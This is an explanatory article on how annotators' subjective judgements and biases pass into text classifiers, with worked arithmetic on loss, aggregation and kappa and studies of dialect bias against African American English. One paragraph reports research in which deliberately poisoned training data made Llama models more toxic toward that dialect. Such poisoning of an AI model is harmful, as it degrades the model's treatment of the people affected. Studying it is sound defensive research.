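# How annotators' subjective judgements and biases carry into text classifiers

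## What a text classifier learns from the people who label its examples

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories. Classifiers filter spam, sort customer reviews into favourable and unfavourable, and flag offensive comments under news articles. Engineers usually build one from examples rather than writing the rules by hand. People called annotators label each example with the category it belongs to, and a statistical model finds the patterns of wording that go with each label. The University of Cambridge's course notes *Labelling* (2024) treat this work as a form of programming, in which a label instructs the system, by example, how to behave in a certain kind of case.

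A small set of human labels can influence how a classifier labels a much larger set of texts. For *Ex Machina*, an early study of personal attacks on Wikipedia, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) collected human labels for just over 100,000 comments and used them to train a classifier that labelled 63 million comments. Today a large language model often supplies some of the labels, or classifies the texts itself from a written description of the category. People still write that description and label the texts that careful teams use to check the model.

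### One turn of the loop

A news site that wants a classifier for offensive comments must first define "offensive". The best-known such classifier is Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that will close after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) quotes the service's definition of a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion. Someone has to judge whether each comment fits those adjectives.

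Next the team recruits annotators, who may be crowdworkers or its own readers or moderators, and picks comments for them to read. A random sample contains few offensive comments. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) used 1.25 million comments from Civil Comments, an archive of comments from news sites. They counted a comment as toxic when at least half of its crowd raters called it toxic, and 7.6% met that test. The raters saw each comment alone, without the one it replied to.

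Several annotators usually label the same comment, and the team must turn their answers into one training target, a step called aggregation. It can keep the majority's answer or the share of annotators who said yes, known as a soft label. The team then trains a model on most of the labelled comments and tests it on the rest. It looks at the mistakes, collects more labels and trains the model again. Andersen (2023), in *Why Do We Need Domain-Experts for End-to-End Text Classification?*, traces this cycle to a "train-feedback-correct loop" that Fails and Olsen described in 2003, and notes that the cycle can continue after the classifier is in use.

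Many of the choices made while collecting labels go unrecorded. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had run or done annotation work. One interviewee had asked crowdworkers to rate how clear websites' terms of service were, and first had to decide whether to strip out the page formatting. Removing it risked losing the bold type and font sizes that help make a document clear, but keeping it risked making the text unreadable. That decision affects every label that follows, though it would not usually be called a judgement about clarity.

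### How labels become a score

Training works by penalty. The model reads a comment and produces a score *s* between 0 and 1. The training program compares the score with the label *y* (1 for offensive, 0 for not), computes a penalty, and adjusts the model's internal settings slightly in whatever direction would have made the penalty smaller. It repeats this over the whole set of examples, often many times. The usual penalty is cross-entropy:

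loss = −[*y* log *s* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *s*)]

A confident score on the wrong side costs a great deal, and a confident score on the right side costs almost nothing.

Now suppose annotators differ over a comment, and a share *p* of them would call it offensive. The model sees only the text. It has no way to anticipate which annotator's label it will meet, so what matters is the average penalty:

expected loss = −[*p* log *s* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *s*)]

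Setting the derivative with respect to *s* to zero gives *p*/*s* = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *s*), and the only solution is *s* = *p*. If eight annotators in ten would call the comment offensive, a score of 0.8 gives an average penalty of about 0.50. A score of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a score of 0.99 gives 0.93 because the two annotators in ten who disagree each add a large penalty. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) works through the same case. The model therefore does best by predicting the share of annotators who would apply the label, and the formula has no term for whether the comment is in fact offensive.

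That share depends on who the annotators are. Let the annotator pool, meaning everyone whose labels go into the dataset, contain groups *g* that supply shares *w_g* of the labels, and let *p_g*(*x*) be the fraction of group *g* that would call text *x* offensive. If the team hands out texts without regard to group, the ideal score is

*s*(*x*) = Σ *w_g* · *p_g*(*x*)

Suppose 20% of the site's regular commenters and 70% of its occasional readers would object to a certain remark. The ideal score is 0.35 if regulars make up 70% of the annotator pool and 0.55 if they make up 30%, even though nobody's opinion differs between the two cases. Each group's weight depends on how many labels it contributes rather than how many annotators it has, so an annotator who labels ten times as many comments as a colleague has ten times the influence.

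Real models only approximate this. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) point out in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that the true label probability minimises cross-entropy over all conceivable predictors, whereas training searches a restricted family of predictors and stops at an approximate optimum. They give an example in which logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, minimises this loss but still produces badly distorted probabilities. Large modern networks are often well calibrated, which means that among texts with a score of 0.4, about 40% carry the label. But the "ground truth" here is the average label, so a perfectly calibrated classifier reproduces its annotators' opinions, biased or not, in the right proportions.

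Aggregating labels can also break the correspondence between a classifier's scores and the share of annotators who would choose a label. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, show that a model trained on majority votes learns how majorities label rather than how individuals do. If 35% of annotators would object to a comment and five annotators vote independently, a majority objects about 24% of the time, so the model's target is 0.24 instead of 0.35. Majority voting pushes scores away from the middle and makes annotators appear to agree more than they did. In their analysis, however, it holds up better when the model's assumptions about how people label are wrong.

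To act on a score, the team needs a threshold above which the classifier assigns the category. With soft labels, a threshold of 0.5 roughly means hiding a comment if most annotators would object, while 0.3 means hiding it if about three in ten would. More training data can't settle which threshold to use, because the choice depends on whose offence the team decides should count.

In practice users often cannot read the score as the share of people who would find a comment toxic. Perspective was trained on such shares. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) reports that 3 to 10 crowdworkers rated each comment, and that a comment was labelled 0.6 if 6 out of 10 called it toxic. *Bubble reachers and uncivil discourse in polarized online public sphere* (2024) repeats the documentation's explanation that a score of 0.8 means eight in ten people would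 find the comment toxic. But Hartmann and colleagues found that Jigsaw normalised the scores against an artificial set, half toxic and half not, so they don't correspond to any real share. If the normalisation only changed the base rate, a score of 0.8 would correspond to about 0.25 among comments of which 7.6% are toxic. Researchers also chose thresholds study by study, often without reporting them.

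### Three people and one comment

Suppose three annotators read the reply "Whatever you say, boss." Ana marks it offensive because she hears contempt in it. Ben marks it not offensive because he reads it as banter. Chloe agrees with Ben, but at the end of a long shift she marks it offensive by mistake. When they label the reply again a week later, Ana and Ben repeat their answers and Chloe changes hers.

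Ana and Ben differ because of subjectivity, and they still differ when each applies their own view carefully. Chloe's first label is random error, a slip with no consistent direction. Here it changes the two-to-one verdict from "not offensive" to "offensive", but with thirty annotators it would have little effect. Collecting more labels averages out slips, but it doesn't reduce the difference between Ana and Ben, only measures it more precisely.

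Annotators' disagreements have a mix of causes. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, annotators reviewed and categorised their own disagreements. They had originally given identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and set aside cases where they accepted each other's answers as equally right, agreement was at least 72% on every question, and most of the remaining disagreement was subjective. Some disagreement also comes from the text rather than the annotators. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a reclaimed slur, which nobody can classify as hate speech or not without knowing who wrote it.

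We can't yet say which of the three annotators is biased. NIST's *Bias*, an entry in the US standards institute's forensic-science lexicon, defines the term as the difference between the mean of several measurements and "a known true value". Somebody can supply that value for a thermometer, but for "Whatever you say, boss" somebody has to choose a substitute. This substitute is the reference standard, which the labels are supposed to match.

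One possible standard is a written policy, and who counts as biased then depends on its rules. If the site forbids mocking other users, the right label is "offensive", and Ben and Chloe are biased, provided they also label other sarcastic replies as not offensive. If the site forbids only slurs and threats, Ana is biased.

The standard could instead be a population's views. Suppose a survey finds that 5% of the site's readers object to the reply. One in three of these annotators objects on reflection, so if the same gap appears on similar comments, the pool is biased towards objecting, even though no individual annotator has done anything wrong. The team must still say which population it means, since the people such remarks usually target may answer differently from readers as a whole. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021)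 introduced names for the two approaches that suit these standards. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own views, and in prescriptive annotation, they apply a single view set by the guidelines.

Some categories, unlike offensiveness, involve a fact that someone can check independently, and misleading health claims may be one of them. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, imagine two annotators who judge the claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures. One marks it true both times and the other marks it false both times. The second annotator is as consistent as Ana, but wrong. In the paper's notation, if text *j* has a single truth μ_j, an annotator's stable departure from it is error. If each annotator *i* can have their own truth, μ_j + δ_ij, the labels are also meant to capture the personal reading δ_ij.

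Teams sometimes use two standards without noticing. Perspective's published definition of toxicity required a comment to be both rude or similar and likely to drive people away. Hartmann and colleagues read the instructions to annotators as accepting either condition alone. On that reading, an annotator who labelled a rude remark toxic when it would drive nobody away followed the instructions but contradicted the definition that users saw. Research on bias has often been just as imprecise. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas, Daumé and colleagues (2020) surveyed 146 papers on "bias" in language technology and found that their motivations were often vague and inconsistent, with little reasoning about which behaviour harms whom.

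### What agreement between annotators can show

Since a reference standard is often expensive or disputed, most teams check something easier: whether annotators agree with one another. Raw agreement flatters them when a category is rare. Suppose two annotators read 100 comments and each marks 10 as offensive, with 5 in common. They agree on 90 of the 100, but two people who marked 10 at random would agree on 82 on average. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

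κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ = (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha is similar. It equals one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and it can handle more than two annotators, missing labels and ordered scales. Neither measure has an agreed threshold for a good value.

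A low agreement score is a reason to look for unclear instructions or careless work. It may also just reflect differences like the one between Ana and Ben, which a team that wants a population's views has no reason to remove. A high score is easier to misread. Two annotators who both treat every swear word as an insult will agree perfectly, and both will be wrong under any policy that permits swearing. A researcher told Harvey and colleagues about a team that was coding trial transcripts for gender stereotypes and switched from single sentences to longer exchanges because agreement would rise. The team could then no longer count how often a stereotype was repeated, and repetition was part of what might sway a jury. Harvey and colleagues also cite a count that found 56 papers, out of more than 80,000 in a large archive of language research, that reported asking annotators to label the same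 item twice, the simple check that exposed Chloe's slip.

Yue and Vance show that agreement can mislead, using language models as annotators. They compared model labels with the crowd's majority on about 60,000 news comments. Ratings from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 reached a kappa of 0.31 and labels from Google's Gemma 3 reached 0.26, which would make Haiku the better choice. They then asked whether comments grow more toxic deeper in a reply thread. By the crowd's labels, toxicity falls by 0.16 percentage points per level. Gemma's labels also show a fall, of 0.22 points, but Haiku's ratings show a rise of 0.23. Haiku tends to wrongly treat the word "you" as hostile, and people say "you" more often deeper in an exchange. Yue and Vance prove that even a kappa of 0.9 is compatible with anything from a steep fall to a steep rise. Mistakes spread evenly across a thread only make a real trend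 look weaker. Mistakes can create or reverse a trend only if they are concentrated in particular kinds of comment, and kappa cannot show whether they are, because it pools all the comments together.

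## How annotators' judgements become the classifier's decisions

Two groups of annotators may read the same kind of comment differently. Suppose group A flags it as offensive 70% of the time and group B 10%. If group A supplies 80% of the labels, the share of "offensive" labels is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58, and an ideal classifier gives every such comment that score. If the two groups supply equal numbers of labels, the score is 0.40. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier trained mostly on group A's labels flags all of these comments, and the one trained on equal numbers flags none.

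If *w* is group A's share of the labels, the score is 0.1 + 0.6*w*, which exceeds 0.5 when *w* exceeds two-thirds. Raising group A's share from 66% to 67% raises the score by only 0.006, but it reverses the decision on every comment of this kind.

If the goal is to reflect the site's readers, and they divide evenly between the two groups, the reference standard is 0.40 and the first pool overstates it by 0.18. If 80% of the readers think like group A, the first pool has no bias.

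### Why more labels do not help

Teams that doubt their labels often pay for more of them. Suppose a team draws annotators at random from the first pool and takes a majority vote. With three annotators, the majority flags the comment with probability 0.58³ + 3 × 0.58² × 0.42, or about 0.62. With 101 annotators, the probability is about 0.95. In the even pool, the same increase lowers the probability from 0.35 to 0.02. Adding annotators therefore makes each pool's majority vote more consistent, and makes the two pools' labels more likely to differ.

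Soft labels don't escape the problem. If the right share is 0.40 and the team estimates it from *n* labels drawn from the first pool, then

expected squared error = bias² + variance = 0.18² + (0.58 × 0.42)/*n*

With three labels this comes to 0.114, and with 101 to 0.035. The extra labels remove nearly all of the random error but none of the bias. Because the bias term doesn't contain *n*, the result can never fall below 0.032.

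A threshold has much the same effect as a very large majority vote. In the first pool, 42% of the labels on these comments were "not offensive", yet the classifier flags every comment. So even a classifier whose scores match its annotators perfectly can make far more uniform decisions than they do.

All this assumes that the classifier can recognise the disputed kind of comment from its wording. Dialect is a case where it often can.

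### African American English and the "offensive" label

African American English (AAE) is a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary, spoken by many African Americans and some other people. Some of its everyday expressions contain words that outsiders read as insults or swearing. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "I saw his ass yesterday", which AAE speakers understand as a harmless way of saying "I saw him yesterday". Perspective API scored the AAE sentence at 95% toxic and the other at under 10%.

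Sap and colleagues examined two widely used collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers. In the first, at least three annotators sorted each of 24,783 tweets into hate speech, offensive language or neither. In the second, five annotators sorted each of about 100,000 tweets into hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. Twitter didn't record its users' race, so the researchers estimated each tweet's dialect with a statistical model that links word choice to the census make-up of the places people tweet from. The estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English (AAE) had a correlation of 0.42 with the "offensive" label in the first collection and about 0.35 with the "abusive" label in the second. Its correlation with "hate speech" in the first collection was close to zero, so the link was mainly with the milder and vaguer category.

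They then trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on tweets left out of training. Among tweets that the annotators had not labelled offensive, the first classifier wrongly flagged 46.3% of those in AAE and 9.0% of those in white-aligned English, the wording that the dialect model associates with white areas. For the second classifier and the "abusive" label, the figures were 26.0% and 4.5%. Overall accuracy did not reveal this disparity, since the first classifier was right on 94.3% of AAE tweets and only 87.5% of white-aligned ones.

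The gap also appeared in tweets from other datasets. On a collection of 56 million tweets, the first classifier gave AAE tweets an average probability of 39% of being offensive, compared with 19% for white-aligned tweets. The gap was smaller on tweets from survey participants who had reported their own race, with averages of 20% for African American authors and 13.5% for white authors. Nobody had labelled these tweets for offence, so the comparison depends on Sap and colleagues' stated assumption that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another.

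None of this yet shows that annotators misread AAE, because the first collection came from a search for terms on a list of hate speech, and AAE tweets found this way may not be typical. The researchers therefore ran an experiment that kept the tweets the same and changed only the information annotators received. They collected five annotations for each of 1,351 tweets in every condition, using different workers each time. One group saw only the text. A second group also saw the tweet's likely dialect and were told to treat it as a clue to the author's race. The researchers asked a third group to think about the author's likely race directly.

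Workers judged whether an AAE tweet could offend anyone, with "no" scored as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. The average was 0.55 for those who saw only the text, and 0.44 both for those given the dialect and for those given the race prompt. The share who answered "yes" fell from 42.5% with only the text to 33.1% with the dialect and 30.1% with the race prompt. When workers judged whether the tweet offended them personally, only the race prompt made a significant difference, lowering the average from 0.33 to 0.25.

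This is good evidence that part of the "offensive" label comes from what annotators know about the speaker, but weaker evidence about which rating is right. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, a possibility that Sap and colleagues raise. They also did not retrain a classifier on the new labels, so we don't know how much of the gap in false positives would have gone away.

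Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, tested how general the pattern was. They trained a classifier on each of five Twitter datasets, including the two that Sap and colleagues used, and ran all five classifiers on tweets from users whose language the same dialect model rated as predominantly black-aligned or white-aligned. The table gives one category from each dataset.

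| Who labelled the training tweets | Category | Flagged, black-aligned | Flagged, white-aligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers, with an outside reviewer | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Feminist and anti-racism activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Crowdworkers, tweets found by keyword | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| A research team | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Crowdworkers, partly random sample | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

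Black-aligned tweets had the higher rate in nine of the eleven comparisons across all the negative categories. One comparison showed no significant difference, and white-aligned tweets had the higher rate in the other, a "racism" category that the classifier almost never used. The activists' labels produced a larger ratio than two of the other four datasets in the table, so committed or expert annotators do not necessarily solve the problem.

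To check whether the gaps arose because the two sets of tweets differ in content, Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets containing the same keyword. Most of the gaps shrank and a few reversed. Among tweets with the reclaimed form of the n-word, the classifier trained on the keyword-based dataset labelled 58% of black-aligned tweets and 65% of white-aligned ones as hate speech. Other gaps remained, and the gap for tweets containing "bitch" grew, with the classifier trained on the partly random sample labelling 7.4% of black-aligned tweets and 2.7% of white-aligned ones as hate speech. So word frequency explains some of the original difference but probably not all of it. The researchers had no labels for the tweets they tested, and they concede that they can't rule out real differences in how often the two sets contain abuse.

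### Copying, exaggerating and inheriting

A classifier can end up treating a dialect more harshly by at least three routes, and they call for different repairs.

The classifier may copy its annotators. In the arithmetic at the start of this section, the annotator pool flags a kind of text 58% of the time, and the classifier gives that kind of text a score of 0.58.

A classifier may exaggerate a correlation in the labels. Suppose annotators labelled 60% of the African American English (AAE) tweets in a training set offensive and 40% of the rest, and suppose the classifier can recognise the dialect but can't tell which tweets within each dialect are offensive. The best it can do is give every AAE tweet a score of 0.6 and every other tweet a score of 0.4. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags every AAE tweet and no others, so a gap of 20 percentage points in the labels becomes a gap of 100 points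 in the decisions. Every AAE tweet that the annotators labelled harmless is then a false positive. A classifier that makes better use of the rest of the text would rely less on dialect and so exaggerate the gap less.

The false positives that Sap and colleagues counted seem to come from this second route. They measured each classifier against its own annotators' labels, so a classifier that copied those labels perfectly would have had no false positives in either dialect. Their figures also show how strongly dialect predicted the label. The first classifier made errors on 5.7% of all AAE test tweets and wrongly flagged 46.3% of those that weren't labelled offensive, so at most about 12% of the AAE tweets can have lacked the "offensive" label. In a dataset like that, guessing "offensive" for every AAE tweet is right nearly nine times in ten, whatever the reason for the imbalance. Garg, Masud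 and colleagues (2022), in *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, attribute spurious links between words and labels to both how a team samples its texts and how people annotate them.

The third route starts before any labelling. Most current classifiers start from a language model pretrained on a huge quantity of ordinary text, which a team then adjusts with labelled examples. The model may already carry associations from that text. Science News' *AI generates harsher punishments for people who use Black dialect* describes a 2024 paper in *Nature* in which language models, including the early systems GPT-2 and RoBERTa, produced words such as "suspicious" and "aggressive" about people who used AAE. When the researchers asked about African Americans outright, the models produced overwhelmingly positive words, according to the University of Chicago's *AI is biased against speakers of African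 American English, study finds*. GPT-2 and RoBERTa had learned only by predicting words in text, so the association cannot have come from annotators of offensive comments.

Even when labels don't depend on anyone's sense of offence, a dialect gap can appear because the training data contains too little of the dialect. An abstract in the US National Science Foundation's public-access repository describes classifiers that identify tweets about influenza. African American English (AAE) made up 2% to 5% of the examples in each class, and the false positive rates for AAE and standard English differed by 1 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset.

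Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, isolated this effect more cleanly in filters that block harmful requests to image generators. They had a language model rewrite 4,616 prompts in five English dialects, including AAE, and gave every version of a prompt the same label, so the labels could not be biased against a dialect. When they trained a small pretrained model on standard English alone, its false positive rates on the dialects differed from its rate on standard English by an average of 11.5 percentage points. The difference fell to 5.2 points when dialect examples made up 0.5% of the training data, and to about 0.1 points at 1%. Most teams would probably need more dialect data than this, because the harmless prompts came from ordinary photo captions and the harmful ones from a collection of risky prompts, which made the two easy to tell apart. The balanced model classified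 almost all of them correctly.

### How a study could tell the routes apart

Comparing the annotators' and the classifier's judgements of the same texts shows whether the classifier copies or exaggerates the annotators' bias. If annotators flag AAE texts 20 percentage points more often than other texts, and the classifier's average score for AAE texts is also 20 points higher, the classifier is copying. If the gap in its decisions is larger than that, comparing its scores with its decisions shows whether the threshold widened the gap. The annotators should come from the same pool as those who labelled the training data, because otherwise a difference between the two pools would look like an effect of the classifier.

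An experiment could separate the pretrained model's contribution from the annotators'. A team could collect two sets of labels for the same texts, one from its usual pool of annotators and one from a pool of AAE speakers, and use each set to train both a pretrained model and a model that starts from scratch. If the gap between dialects changes with the set of labels, it comes from the annotators. A gap that appears only in the pretrained models, whichever labels they learned from, was present before they were trained on the labels. Using equal amounts of AAE and standard English text would also rule out a shortage of AAE text as the cause.

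Each study so far covers part of this design. Davidson and colleagues deliberately used a simple model based on word counts, with no pretrained component, so the gaps in their table can't come from pretraining. But without labels on the test tweets, they could not tell whether the model copied the gaps in the annotators' labels or exaggerated them. Sap and colleagues could compare predictions with labels, but their classifiers started from pretrained word vectors, lists of numbers that represent each word by the words that tend to appear near it. Their experiment with dialect information changed the labels but not the models.

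*Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2021) draws on a theory in social psychology that people judge groups by their warmth and competence. An initial survey linked annotators' own stereotypes to how they labelled posts about eight social groups. The researchers then analysed 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 trained research assistants had labelled for hate speech. They used word vectors built from Wikipedia to measure how closely each social group's name was associated with words for warmth and competence. The assistants disagreed more over posts that mentioned groups with colder or less competent associations.

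Next they trained a classifier, based on the pretrained model BERT, 100 times, each time on a different random 80% of the posts, and compared its predictions on the rest with the assistants' majority vote. The classifiers were more likely both to wrongly flag harmless posts and to miss real hate speech when the posts mentioned groups stereotyped as cold and incompetent. The share of harmless posts wrongly flagged ranged from about 3% of those that mentioned "Buddhist" to all of those that mentioned "bisexual".

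The title of the paper says that classifiers *learn* these stereotypes, and the results fit that reading, but they also fit at least two others. BERT was trained on Wikipedia too, so it may have learned the associations there. And where annotators disagree more, their majority vote is harder to predict, so any classifier will make more mistakes of both kinds, whether or not it has a stereotype of its own. The researchers measured stereotypes in language rather than in the 18 people who labelled the posts, so the annotators' own contribution remains unsettled.

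### The dialect effect in current systems

Researchers have kept testing newer systems for the effect, and most still find it, though not always in the same form.

The broadest test covers general-purpose language models, which many teams now use to classify text from a written instruction alone. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) wrote pairs of short texts with the same content, one in standard English and one with documented features of AAE, and had 19 models label them, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On 20 pairs of angry or confrontational messages, 18 of the 19 models labelled the AAE version toxic more often, by 9 percentage points on average, and all 19 labelled it angry more often. On a separate set of self-introductions, the models labelled the AAE versions professional in tone less often,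 by 77 percentage points.

Nobody had trained these models on labels for Törnberg's task, which points to the third route. Annotators may still be involved, because companies tune such models with people's judgements of which answers are better. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) examined reward models, which learn those judgements and score a language model's answers during tuning. The reward models' accuracy in matching human preferences was 4% lower on African American texts than on mainstream white English, and they often gave the African American version the lower score. Classifiers may also add to the problem by filtering the text used to train later models. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research by Deas and colleagues which found that African American language makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major pretraining datasets, and that automatic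 filters for quality and toxicity remove a disproportionate amount of it.

A model's existing bias may also make it more sensitive to bad training data. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, fed Llama models a small amount of deliberately corrupted data. The models' replies to AAE became significantly more toxic, while their replies to standard English barely changed, and the effect was stronger in larger models. The researchers measured the text that models write rather than the labels they assign, so the results only suggest that classifiers might be affected in the same way.

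Replacing human annotators with a language model doesn't keep bias out of the classifier. Okpala and Cheng (2025), in *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, had GPT-4 and Llama 3 relabel seven hate speech datasets and trained classifiers on the results. The classifiers put tweets in African American English (AAE) in negative categories more often than standard English ones, and had more false positives on them. Telling the language models a tweet's dialect increased the bias, whereas Sap and colleagues had found that it reduced bias in human annotators.

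None of these comparisons show how AAE speakers themselves would judge the texts. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) used their judgements as the reference standard, though for emotion rather than offence. African American annotators fluent in AAE supplied all the labels for about 400 AAE-heavy tweets from Los Angeles, while a mixed group labelled a similar number of other tweets. SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, wrongly detected anger in 25% of the tweets with little or no AAE and in 60% of the AAE-heavy ones. GPT-4o mini made this mistake less often overall, but its rate was 2.8 times as high on the AAE-heavy tweets as on the others. The AAE speakers marked more anger than the other annotators did, so the gap isn't simply due to a reluctance to see it. For joy, anger and disgust, the models agreed more with the annotators who didn't speak the dialect.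 The study was small, with three AAE-speaking annotators, and about a quarter of the AAE-heavy tweets had a label from only one of them.

Specialised moderation services are harder to sum up. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to five commercial services and found that all of them over-flagged reclaimed slurs and content about Black people, but the study tested topics and particular words more than dialect. Kim and colleagues tested dialect on both existing filters and ones they trained, and the results varied by filter. An open-source filter from 2022 wrongly blocked 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard English, 32.4% of the same prompts in AAE and 43.8% in Chicano English. The rate for Indian English was close to that for standard English, and the rate for Jamaican English was lower, at 8%. Random typing errors that altered the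 prompts by a similar amount had almost no effect on the filter's false positives, so unfamiliar spelling can't fully explain the differences.

OpenAI's moderation service showed no such penalty. It wrongly flagged about 0.2% of harmless prompts in standard English and no more than that in AAE. But it caught fewer of the harmful prompts in AAE (26.9%) than in standard English (30.0%). A language model generated the dialect prompts in these tests and no native speaker checked them, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain. A team that looked only at false positives would have found nothing wrong with the service. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, found the same problem in five open moderation systems tested in eleven languages. When only false positives were counted, the language a system handled worst could appear to be the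 one it treated most fairly.

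## Defining the category and designing the labelling task

*Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) makes the intended use of the trained system the starting point of any annotation task. A news site needs prescriptive annotation if the classifier will enforce the site's rules, and descriptive annotation if it will show editors which comments upset readers.

### Asking for opinions or applying a rule

Descriptive annotation is like an opinion survey with thousands of questions. A team can use the answers to see which comments divide readers, to train on soft labels, and to estimate how many users would accept a moderation decision. But the team must decide whose opinions it wants and recruit those people, and it may need dozens or even hundreds of annotators to get a fair picture of opinion on a single comment. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger and colleagues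 reviewed 11 datasets of hate speech and other abuse, most of which had five or fewer annotators per text. With no rule to check answers against, the team also has trouble telling careless answers from unusual opinions.

Prescriptive annotation suits a company that has to apply one policy to everybody. Such policies can be long. In 2021, for example, a whistleblower leaked 300 pages of guidelines for Facebook's moderators. Under this approach, disagreement means that either an annotator misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are unclear, and the team can find out which. Written guidelines also let outsiders read the chosen view and object to it. But somebody has to choose that view, and no guidelines cover every comment, so annotators still have to judge some for themselves.

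A team that doesn't choose between the two gets labels that serve neither purpose. Suppose the site simply asks "Is this comment offensive?", and half of the annotators answer for themselves while the other half try to apply the site's rules. Take the reply "Whatever you say, boss" again, with 5% of readers objecting to it and rules that forbid mockery. The expected share of "offensive" labels is

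0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.525

This figure is ten times the share of readers who object, yet it makes a clear violation of the rules look borderline. The team could correct the figure if they knew how many annotators had read the question each way, but the labels don't record this.

Röttger and colleagues judged that two of the 11 datasets followed neither approach clearly. One was the tweet collection in which Sap and colleagues had found a link between dialect and the "offensive" label. Its annotators received a short definition of hate speech but had to guess the writer's intent to apply it. Researchers have since reused tweets from this collection to test how task design affects labels.

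### One set of tweets, three sets of instructions

Röttger and colleagues took 200 of these tweets and randomly divided 60 UK crowdworkers into three groups of 20. Every group labelled all 200 tweets as hateful or not. The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and had detailed guidelines to consult. A control group answered the prescriptive question but had only a short definition to consult, which said that hate speech is abusive and targets a protected group or its members.

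| Group | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Give your own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | One-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two annotators. It is low in the first and last rows because most labels fell into one category, so chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement.

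The control group matters most to a team on a small budget. Its members had the prescriptive question and a definition, but agreed with each other no more than people who were giving their opinions. The two groups also didn't differ systematically in which tweets their members disagreed about. So a team that writes a one-sentence definition is probably collecting opinions, even if it thinks it is collecting policy decisions.

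The experiment exaggerates how much people normally disagree, because the researchers used only tweets that had split the original three annotators two to one. Members of the prescriptive group applied the guidelines in much the same way as each other, but the researchers measured only this agreement and did not check whether the group applied the guidelines as their writers intended.

### Bias that starts in the instructions

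Detailed guidelines usually include examples, and annotators may copy more from an example than its writer intended. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) studied this in 14 benchmarks, standard datasets for testing how well models understand language. The annotators for these benchmarks wrote texts, mostly questions for a model to answer, whereas annotators for a text classifier normally label existing texts.

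For each benchmark, the researchers identified the most common word pattern among the examples in the instructions. On average, 72.7% of the examples followed it, as did 60.5% of the texts annotators then wrote. In one set of questions about the duration of events, all three examples used "how long", and so did 87.6% of the collected questions, although "for how much time" would also have worked. For two of the benchmarks, the researchers compared texts collected with and without examples and found the pattern much less often in those collected without them. This is good evidence that annotators were copying the examples and that the task did not require the pattern.

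Copying also made models look better than they were, because the same patterns appeared in many of the test questions. Across seven of the benchmarks, smaller models scored about 7% lower on test questions without the pattern than on those with it, and larger models scored about 3% lower. Training the models only on questions that followed the pattern widened the gap to about 25% for smaller models and 8% for larger ones.

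Annotators who only label text can't add imitations of the examples they are given to a dataset, but they could still use those examples to judge what the category excludes. If every offensive example contains a swear word, annotators may not label polite contempt as offensive. Parmar and colleagues did not test whether this happens.

A more recent experiment is closer to labelling. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) had 354 people in the United States rate news articles for four kinds of bias on a scale from 1 to 6. For each kind, every participant received one of six definitions at random. The definitions covered three concepts from the research literature, each in a short version and a longer one with more explanation and examples.

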